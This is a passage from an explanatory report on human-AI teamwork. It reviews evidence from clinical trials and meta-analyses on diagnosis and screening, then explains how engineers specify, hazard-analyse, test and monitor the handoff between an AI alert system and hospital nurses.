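Results differed by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair scored 0.27 below the better partner working alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair scored 0.19 above. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, so it is fairly clear that pairs do better at creating than at deciding. It is much less clear that they beat both partners at creating, because that figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document mixes parts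 that need human knowledge with routine parts that AI can fill in. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

Who was better alone mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may also contribute, which is that an expert loses nothing by ignoring weak advice, while someone who overrules a better AI usually lowers the score. This standard arrangement seems to work best where the AI is weaker, and such cases may become less common because AI is improving quickly.

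Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, the pairs slightly outperformed the better partner working alone, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

These averages may be a poor guide for a particular hospital or office, partly because results varied enormously between experiments. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types of team, which differ in how members depend on each other and who leads. They doubt that findings transfer between types. Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that an organisation may want to involve a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a few very serious errors.

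The AI in these experiments was mostly older than today's language models. In October 2026, the same researchers published a second analysis, limited to generative AI and based on almost entirely different papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. But the overall pattern matches what the researchers had found by hand.

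The new analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of the comparisons include a score for the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI's performance.

In the new analysis, pairs that divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with the better partner. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. This may be because explanations make people accept more of the AI's advice, as Bansal and colleagues found, which helps when the AI is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as ideas to test in future experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

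### Splitting cases instead of sharing them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average, as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes.

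Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion, a mistake researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the two opinions as independent when both came largely from the same image. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and the radiologist and the AI each estimate an 80% probability that one patient has it, or odds of 4 to 1. If they relied on unrelated evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both estimates were based on the same shadow on the X-ray, the probability would still be 80%.

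Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. This supports using the deferral rule rather than giving radiologists the AI's advice. But as in the study of retinal photographs, they worked out the best division of cases from answers they had already collected.

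The same person can show both automation neglect and automation bias, dismissing good advice on one case and following bad advice on the next. The balance can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but as with approvals of an agent's requests, the rejection rate alone can't show whether people were still checking.

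### Doctors with a language model

Doctors can gain little from consulting a language model that is much better at diagnosis than they are. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

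The result was better in the same group's second trial, of decisions about treating and managing patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone.

AI has since improved a great deal. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, including one on real emergency cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a larger gap for its system, MAI-DxO, which starts with the patient's complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1%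 for generalist doctors. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

The doctors could use reference materials but worked alone. Specialists or whole teams usually handle such difficult cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Most of the system's accuracy came from the language model inside it, since GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9%.

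Microsoft's study tested AI and doctors separately, so it can't show how well they would do together. But its results do show that a doctor with the final say would have to be selective about overruling the AI to improve on its accuracy. The AI was right on about 253 of the 304 cases and wrong on about 51. A doctor who overruled 10% of its right answers would get about 25 of those cases wrong, and would have to correct about half of the AI's wrong answers to match its accuracy.

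The cases were also simulations, in which the AI could request findings that were already on record. On a ward, somebody has to notice that the patient is confused or that the rash has spread. A sensible handoff might have the doctor examine the patient and question the facts the AI relies on, instead of making a competing diagnosis.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Studies of real services usually test the software, the rule for using it and the staff together. The best evidence of this kind comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan.

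The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. It therefore both advised radiologists and determined how many of them read each scan, but a person still read every scan. If one scan in ten has a score of 10, scans from 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200.

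*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for radiologists without it, and did 44% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly.

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The 12% reduction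 was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't establish complementarity, but another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist with AI therefore found about 6% more than AI alone. The advantage is small, and neither arrangement differed clearly from two radiologists, but this is more encouraging than the average result for decision tasks in laboratory studies.

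*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany, in a project called PRAIM. The software advised radiologists in two ways. It tagged 57% of scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans, an alert that appeared only if the radiologist judged the scan to be clear. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Radiologists therefore had to form their own opinion of these scans first, as in Buçinca's experiment.

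Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and called back about as many women for more tests. The software showed 2,233 safety-net alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal, so the radiologists and the software each caught some cancers the other had missed. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts were right.

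PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Some used the AI program to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which widened the gap between the groups. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. More than half of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so MASAI provides better evidence that AI-supported screening finds cancers that matter.

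Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read and would have called back 15% fewer women than in the comparison group. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in that group, instead of 17.6% higher. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the scans tagged as normal would have been missed. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the radiologists would do with the time they saved.

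### Coloured alerts in Nairobi

Most patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In early 2024, Penda gave these officers a language model that commented on a patient's record when they clicked a button. The officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how the team settled the details in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The team first considered running the check when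 the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that the team had to relax the threshold. The team added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

The study compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. The raters saw only the written records, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down.

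The gains came mostly after Penda began actively supporting the tool's use. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate with the tool fell to 20%. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month and 13% lower afterwards. However, engineers also made the tool much faster during that first month, and the reduction in test-ordering errors was no larger afterwards. Coaching probably helped, but the study can't show how much.

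The clinicians' first entries, made before they saw any alert, also improved. The share of visits in which these entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for colleagues without the tool. This is some evidence that clinicians can learn from such advice, in contrast to the Polish colonoscopy result.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at Penda's clinics to test whether patients recovered better, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. A panel again rated the assisted clinicians'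 diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The trial therefore supports the view that the tool improved clinicians' decisions, as judged by experts, but it didn't show that patients benefited.

This trial added no incentives to use the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% fully and 57% in part. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28% of cases. Following every alert would have meant acting on 42 that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so clinicians were right to use some discretion, but they used far too much. Neither Penda study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so both compare clinicians using AI only with clinicians working without it.

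### Eye screening in Thailand

Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) found that an accurate AI model had problems in use at 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and the model, made by Google, checked the photographs for damage to the retina. Previously, nurses had sent the photographs to a specialist and could wait weeks for a result.

The software rejected unclear photographs with an instruction for the nurse to refer the patient to a specialist, which is a form of deferral. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good pictures, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients with poor photographs faced a trip to a hospital even when the nurse could see nothing wrong, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

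Beede's team relied on observation and interviews and had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether nurses with the software made better decisions than nurses or software alone. It does show that frequent deferrals can overwhelm a service. If the engineers had included the nurse, the room and the journey in the system boundary, they would have had reason to measure the share of unusable photographs before launch. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that the model itself was about as accurate as retina specialists in a Thai screening programme.

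A milder example comes from Britain, where researchers ran Google's breast-screening AI in the background at 12 sites. The scans differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Nobody was harmed, because the AI did not influence care.

### Which handoffs go with gains

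The arrangements that did well mostly gave the person and the machine different jobs. In MASAI the software decided how many people should read a scan, and in PRAIM it looked for what the radiologist had missed. *AutoAnalysis* also found an association between dividing the work and better results. But MASAI randomised the whole package, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the scans. PRAIM's evidence for having the person judge first is also indirect, because no group of radiologists saw the same alerts before reading.

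Penda's experience suggests that advice has to arrive before the decision is settled, interrupt rarely, and come with help for the staff who use it. This evidence is weaker still because it comes from one organisation that changed several things at once. These choices are sensible and cheap enough to copy, but a clinic that copies them should measure the result.

### A trial that could settle the matter

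A decisive trial would use the same software in every group and vary only the handoff. In one group, people would decide alone. In the second, they would see the AI's advice at once, and in the third, they would see it after making their own judgment. In the fourth, a rule would assign each case to either a person or the AI. The researchers would also record the AI's answer to every case before anyone saw it. Penda did something similar when it ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who didn't have it. This would provide the missing comparison with AI alone without needing a group in which the AI decided every case.

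The main obstacle is the number of people a trial needs. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a trial of AI Consult would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in patients' outcomes, because harm is so rare in primary care. Comparing two good handoffs is harder than comparing AI with no AI, because the difference is likely to be smaller. For example, a screening trial would need about 600,000 women in each group to distinguish 6.4 cancers per 1,000 from 6.0 by the usual statistical standards.

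Researchers could make faster progress by studying decisions in which errors are common and soon discovered. In a benefits office, about 2,500 claims in each group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 6%. The number needed in practice would be somewhat higher, because claims decided by the same caseworker tend to go wrong in the same way. Experienced staff would have to re-examine every claim without knowing who or what had decided it. At six minutes each, the 10,000 claims in four groups would take them 1,000 hours.

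## How a handoff is specified, built and tested

Before a hospital can run a trial like that, engineers have to build the handoff, and some of their usual methods don't suit AI. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, found that most work on requirements for military systems assumes software that performs the same way every time. Engineers can fairly easily check whether such software meets a requirement, because it behaves consistently even when it performs badly. Software that learns from data can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from its training examples, and the people around it may then have to take on work that nobody planned.

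The committee also found that engineers had made limited use of HSI in designing human-AI teams, largely because most AI came from research projects and from civilian industries where HSI is uncommon. This was expert judgement in 2022, not a count of projects, and Penda's work on AI Consult shows that some developers have since settled the details with users. The point about requirements still holds, particularly for language models, which can give different answers to the same question.

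To see what changes at each stage, suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient on a general ward is getting worse. Every 15 minutes, it uses the patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and blood results to score their risk of needing intensive care within eight hours, on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or above alerts the patient's nurse, who examines the patient and either calls a doctor or rejects the alert.

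### Requirements for nurse and software together

The engineers begin by finding out how the ward works. The National Academies committee recommended field observation and interviews, and cited the Thai eye clinics as a project whose developers learned about the setting too late. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, gives a procedure for turning interviews into requirements. It advises engineers to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. The first half hour covers the job and its present technology, and the rest covers how the person and the machine would work together. The engineers then label passages in their notes with ten themes, which include the observability, predictability and directability of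 coactive design, and write requirements one theme at a time.

For the alert, the roles might be nurses, doctors on call and the technicians who maintain the patient records, so the minimum is nine interviews. Suppose the engineers also spend two nights on the ward. They notice that nurses measure every patient's pulse and blood pressure on a round but type in the readings up to 40 minutes later. A score that looks current may depend on old readings, so the engineers write a requirement that the alert show the time of each reading it used.

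McDermott and colleagues provide a long list of general requirements to adapt in this way. For example, the machine shall keep false alarms to a minimum and direct attention early enough for the operator to intervene. The second requirement restates the time budget. They compiled the list from published research and warn that some items contradict each other, since no single system needs them all.

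Most of the list specifies what the machine must do. Software could meet every item while nurses went on following its wrong alerts, so the engineers also need requirements for the nurse and the software together:

- Nurses shall reject at least 80% of wrong alerts within ten minutes.
- Nurses shall call a doctor for at least 95% of right alerts within ten minutes.
- Nurses who have the software shall notice at least as many of the patients it misses as nurses who don't have it.

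The hospital needs both of the first two requirements because a nurse could meet the first by rejecting every alert, or the second by always calling a doctor. The third guards against omission errors. All three must also state the conditions under which they apply, such as a night shift with eight patients per nurse and sometimes two alerts within five minutes. Otherwise the supplier could test the alert on rested nurses with one patient each.

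Testing requirements like these takes many trials, because a single success is little evidence of a rate. If the engineers test 100 wrong alerts, nurses must reject at least 87 of them to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is 80% or better. The engineers will need a larger test if each nurse judges several alerts, because one nurse's mistakes tend to be alike.

A hospital could also undermine its own requirements through the contract. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing systems that contain AI, gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the supplier for detecting attacks, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms may rise until the detector is unusable. The guidebook adds that standard measures for balancing missed attacks against false alarms will almost never match what commanders need. A hospital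 that pays its supplier for sensitivity alone has the same problem, and its nurses will have to handle the extra alerts.

### Putting the nurse in the model

Engineers often describe a design in the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), a standard set of diagrams showing a system's parts, what they do and how they connect. Related languages for software agents have generally treated people as outsiders who interact with the system. *Towards a Meta-Model to Specify and Design Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2019) proposed describing people and AI programs in the same terms. In its model, a team has goals, and each goal needs certain roles. A role is a set of responsibilities, each of which needs a human or artificial agent with the capabilities to fulfil it.

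*Systems modeling language extension to support modeling of human‐agent teams* (Miller, McGuirl and colleagues, 2020) turned this into an extension of SysML, with a method that starts from the goals and roles in the existing system. *Applying a Systems Modeling Language Extension to Human–AI Team Design* (Miller and Todd, 2026) describes a later extension and method for designing teams of people and AI agents.

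A simple version for the alert might look like this:

| Responsibility | Who has it | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a patient is getting worse | Software and nurse | Recent readings for the software, time at the bedside for the nurse |
| Judge whether an alert is right | Nurse | Able to reach the patient within five minutes |
| Decide on treatment | Doctor on call | Free to answer the phone |
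| Pause alerts for a patient the nurse has just examined | Nobody | |
| Notice that the software has stopped working | Nobody | |

The two empty rows are useful because they reveal a gap in the design. The nurse cannot tell the software that she has examined the patient and found nothing wrong, so it will send the same alert 15 minutes later. The design needs a connection from the nurse back to the software. Schneider and colleagues found similar gaps when they modelled a hypothetical reconnaissance flight without reliable satellite navigation. Two people and three artificial agents shared 23 responsibilities, and interfaces were missing between one of the artificial agents and a person.

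That example shows that the method can find gaps, but not that engineers who use it build better systems. The model also provides no way to check whether its entries are true. For example, "able to reach the patient within five minutes" is an assumption, like Boeing's assumptions about pilots, until someone times nurses on a busy night.

Once the nurse is in the model, the engineers can specify the handoff as they would a connection between two computers. They state who sends the message, who receives it, what it contains, how the sender confirms that it arrived, and what happens if nobody replies. Here, if the nurse doesn't acknowledge the alert within three minutes, it might go to the nurse in charge of the ward, and after another three minutes without a reply, to the doctor on call.

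Engineers can also compare arrangements in simulation before building any. An article in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes a simulated vehicle crossing a minefield under 21 combinations of human and AI control. On larger maps, the simulated people tired, and the vehicle hit more mines when a person judged every road or approved the AI's answers. The risk held steady when the AI judged alone. Changes of terrain, however, affected people judging alone among the least and an AI that passed its doubtful cases to a person among the most.

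The people in the study were simulated with equations. The researchers chose how accurate they were and how fast they tired, and assumed that the confidence of both person and AI exactly matched their chance of being right. The results can therefore help a hospital choose which arrangements to try with real nurses, but not which one to buy. The article also points out that changing who does what is probably much easier than changing the AI model.

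### What the alert tells the nurse

Hospitals have unusually good evidence that the form of a handover matters. I-PASS is a format doctors use to hand over patients to the next shift. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions of children at nine hospitals before and after junior doctors adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The handovers took no longer than before.

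The study had no group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so other improvements over the same period may have contributed. The hospitals also trained the doctors, watched their handovers and gave them feedback, so the format can't take all the credit. And both sides of each handover were people, who could ask each other questions. It is still a reasonable starting point for an alert, which also has to make sense to a busy person who wasn't there:

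| Part of I-PASS | What the alert shows |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | High risk. About one in three patients with this score need intensive care within eight hours |
| Patient summary | Bed 14, aged 71, two days after bowel surgery. Breaths per minute up from 16 to 26 since 20:00 |
| Action list | Examine within ten minutes. Repeat the blood pressure, last taken at 02:10 |
| Contingency plan | If breathing is still above 24, call the doctor on call |
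| Synthesis by receiver | The nurse chooses "going now", "pass to a colleague" or "already examined" |

The first row includes the machine's uncertainty, which a nurse can't ask it about as she could ask a colleague. The last row makes the nurse responsible for the alert until a colleague accepts it.

Choosing a button is a weak substitute for repeating the main points, since a nurse can do it without reading the message. The engineers could instead require her to enter a fresh breathing rate before rejecting an alert. She would normally have to visit the patient to get one, although she might still record it without taking it in, as Bainbridge pointed out about operators who copy down readings. At two minutes each, ten rejected alerts would take 20 minutes of a shift, which the hospital would need to allow for when deciding how many nurses to employ.

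### Looking for failures before building

The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the design could hurt a patient. One widely used method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), explained in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too short or too long a time.

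STPA treats a person as a controller, as it does software. Both choose commands using a model of the process they control (in a person, a mental model), and that model can be wrong because feedback is missing, late or misleading. Analysts therefore have to work out what the person believed and which feedback led to that belief, rather than stop at "operator error". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, gave an unsafe command, but it fitted the feedback they had.

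STPA works for any kind of controller. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a method specifically for the points where people and AI interact. Analysts draw the activities of the people and the AI in parallel lanes, mark every point where information crosses between them, and apply a general list of failures to each crossing. They then adapt those failures to the system and trace the causes and effects of each one through the diagram.

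The list includes six questions about the machine's behaviour. Here they are for the point where the alert reaches the nurse:

| Question | Possible failure of the alert |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | Seven alerts in ten are wrong |
| Bias: do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most wrong alerts concern patients whose pulse is fast because they are in pain |
| Variability: does the same input give the same output? | A language model summarises the same notes differently each time |
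| Stability: does a small change in input cause a large change in output? | The score hovers around 60, and the alert switches on and off |
| Uncertainty: how does the system handle and report doubt? | The software treats a missing blood result as normal |
| Robustness: does performance decline gradually in unusual cases? | Scores for patients on dialysis are meaningless |

Larwood and colleagues use a second set of questions to find out whether people use the output as the designers intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. In the fourth failure, a patient's scores over 75 minutes are 58, 61, 59, 62, 58 and 61, so the nurse gets three alerts about someone whose condition has hardly changed. After a few nights like this, she may silence her phone. She will then miss the next alert, which could be about a different patient who is getting worse.

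The remedy is to use two thresholds. The alert starts at 60 but resets only when the score falls below 50, so the same six scores produce one alert. Engineers call this hysteresis, and many thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. The drawback is that a patient whose score falls to 52 and then jumps to 75 won't trigger a second alert. The engineers might add a rule that any rise of 15 points also triggers an alert.

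Larwood and colleagues demonstrated the method on an invented air traffic control system, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more failures than STPA or an experienced engineer would. Like STPA, it doesn't show how often a failure will happen. But it takes few resources, and the engineers can use it while the alert is still only a drawing.

### Testing with deliberate mistakes

The hospital can first run the software silently, recording its alerts without showing them to anyone. This tests the software alone at no risk to patients. Suppose the hospital finds that 30% of the alerts are correct.

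The engineers then need a human-in-the-loop test. Forty nurses each work a shortened night shift on a simulated ward with ten alerts, seven of which are wrong, to match the silent run. One more patient gets worse without any alert. A second group of 40 nurses works the same shift without the software.

Suppose the nurses reject 238 of the 280 wrong alerts in time, or 85%, which meets the first requirement. They call a doctor in time for 111 of the 120 correct alerts, or 92.5%, which is short of the required 95%. Seven of the nine failures happen when a second alert arrives while the nurse is still with the first patient. The engineers can send the second alert to a colleague and repeat the test, without retraining anyone or improving the model.

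The third requirement is harder to test. If 22 of the 40 nurses with the software notice the patient it missed, compared with 26 of the 40 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 65% to 55% would take about 370 such cases in each group. The hospital could include several of these patients in each shift, but nurses would soon realise that the software often misses patients and start to watch more closely than they would on a real ward.

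The Department of Defense advises testers to find out whether people and machines made their decisions for valid reasons, because no test can cover enough situations for good outcomes alone to be convincing. For example, a nurse who dismisses alerts without reading them will reject the wrong ones too, and will look careful in the results. Testers could record whether she went to the patient's bedside, or pause the simulation and ask her which patient worries her most and why. They could also ask people to predict what the AI will do, a technique the National Academies committee lists. If nurses expect an alert for a patient on dialysis but the software can't score such patients, they misunderstand what it covers.

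The Department of Defense acknowledges that measures of how well people and AI work together are still evolving. Testers have established ways to measure a person's workload or a machine's accuracy, but they agree less on how to measure cooperation, such as whether control passes between the person and the machine at the right time.

The software also needs its own, stricter test, because a single try can hide inconsistency. Suppose a language model reads nurses' notes on 1,000 patients. It might be right about 970 of them on the first try, but only 860 every time across repeated tries and small changes in wording. For the other 110, the result could depend on how a note was phrased. The engineers should therefore run each test record several times, with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and count the record as passed only if every answer is right.

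### Human Readiness Levels

A hospital manager needs a short answer to whether the alert is ready. For hardware and software, engineers often give one on the nine-step scale of Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA created in the 1970s. The scale omits whether people can use the technology. Human Readiness Levels (HRLs) fill that gap with nine matching steps, set out in a 2021 American standard. Steelman and Handley, in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, list the levels and group them into research (1 to 3), demonstration (4 to 6), and full-scale testing and use (7 to 9). For the alert, they might look like this:

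| HRL | What the team has done | Example for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported basic principles of human behaviour | Reviewed research on how nurses respond to alarms |
| 2 | Defined human-centred concepts and guidelines | Decided that the software advises and the nurse decides |
| 3 | Set human-centred requirements | Written the three requirements for nurse and software |
| 4 | Completed modelling, tests of single tasks and comparisons of designs | Compared a phone alert with a wall screen |
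| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the job | Had nurses judge mock alerts on past cases |
| 6 | Demonstrated the mature design in a realistic setting | Run the simulated night shift |
| 7 | Verified the design in the real setting with representative users | Tried it on one ward |
| 8 | Tested and approved the completed system in real operations | Approved the final version for use |
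| 9 | Used it successfully in the full range of conditions, with monitoring | Run it on every ward and shift, and tracked nurses' performance |

The Department of Defense adopted the standard in August 2025. In its *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), an official explains that the department previously had no way to measure and communicate how mature a programme's HSI was. The department wants the human and technical levels to rise together. If the alert runs reliably on live records but no nurse has tried it, the technical level will be far ahead of the human one, and a manager can see the problem without reading the test reports.

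An HRL is only as reliable as the evidence for it. The standard provides questions and exit criteria for each level, but a team could still reach level 6 with an easy simulation or involve users too late. HFES, the professional society behind the standard, proposed clarifying that level 5 is the latest point to start engaging representative users, and took comments on the proposal until January 2024. For the alert, level 5 would be very late, because the nurses' habit of typing in readings 40 minutes after taking them affects the requirements at level 3.

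### After the launch

A finished aircraft stays much the same for years, but a supplier may update an AI model every few weeks. The National Academies committee concluded that the department's usual practice of testing during development and then in operation won't be sustainable for systems that change this often. It called for user testing before each update, particularly if the update changes what people see or how the system behaves.

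A better model can still worsen the combined performance of the model and the people using it. Suppose the current alert flags 85 of every 100 patients who get worse, and nurses call a doctor for 95% of those flagged, or about 81. A new version flags 90 of the 100 three hours earlier, when many of them still look well. If nurses find nothing wrong with some of these patients and call a doctor for only 75%, about 68 get help after an alert. The supplier would still report that both sensitivity and warning time had improved. The hospital could avoid the loss by telling nurses about the change and having them re-examine these patients after an hour, but only if it found the problem before installing the update.

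Repeating a test with 80 nurses every month is unrealistic. A hospital could run stored records through each new version and bring in nurses only if the alerts change for more than, say, 5% of patients, or if the screen changes at all. The committee noted that developers still need to define which changes are big enough to require a new test with people, so any threshold is a guess that the hospital should revise with experience.

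Between updates, many hospitals would watch the override rate, the share of alerts that nurses reject. Like the approval rate for an agent's requests, it can mislead by itself. If 30% of alerts are right and nurses just meet the first two requirements, they reject 80% of the wrong alerts and 5% of the right ones:

override rate = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 57.5%

Nurses could produce the same 57.5% override rate by rejecting alerts at random, so the hospital also needs a doctor to review a sample of rejected and accepted alerts each month. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, and Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

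The software can also get worse without any update because of concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. If doctors start prescribing a drug that slows the pulse, a model that relies on a fast pulse as a warning sign will miss more patients. In 2022 the National Academies committee found that the Department of Defense had no system for checking its AI periodically for drift. The committee recommended a dedicated maintenance workforce to look after the data, keep checking accuracy and decide when to retrain, as well as a register where users report odd behaviour. The researchers who ran the simulation in INCOSE's magazine similarly concluded that a change of context should trigger a new test. A hospital might list such changes in advance, including new drugs, new monitors and a ward taking a different kind of patient.

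An organization can give an AI more authority as evidence accumulates that it performs well. Suppose a health service lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions after they are issued. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake.

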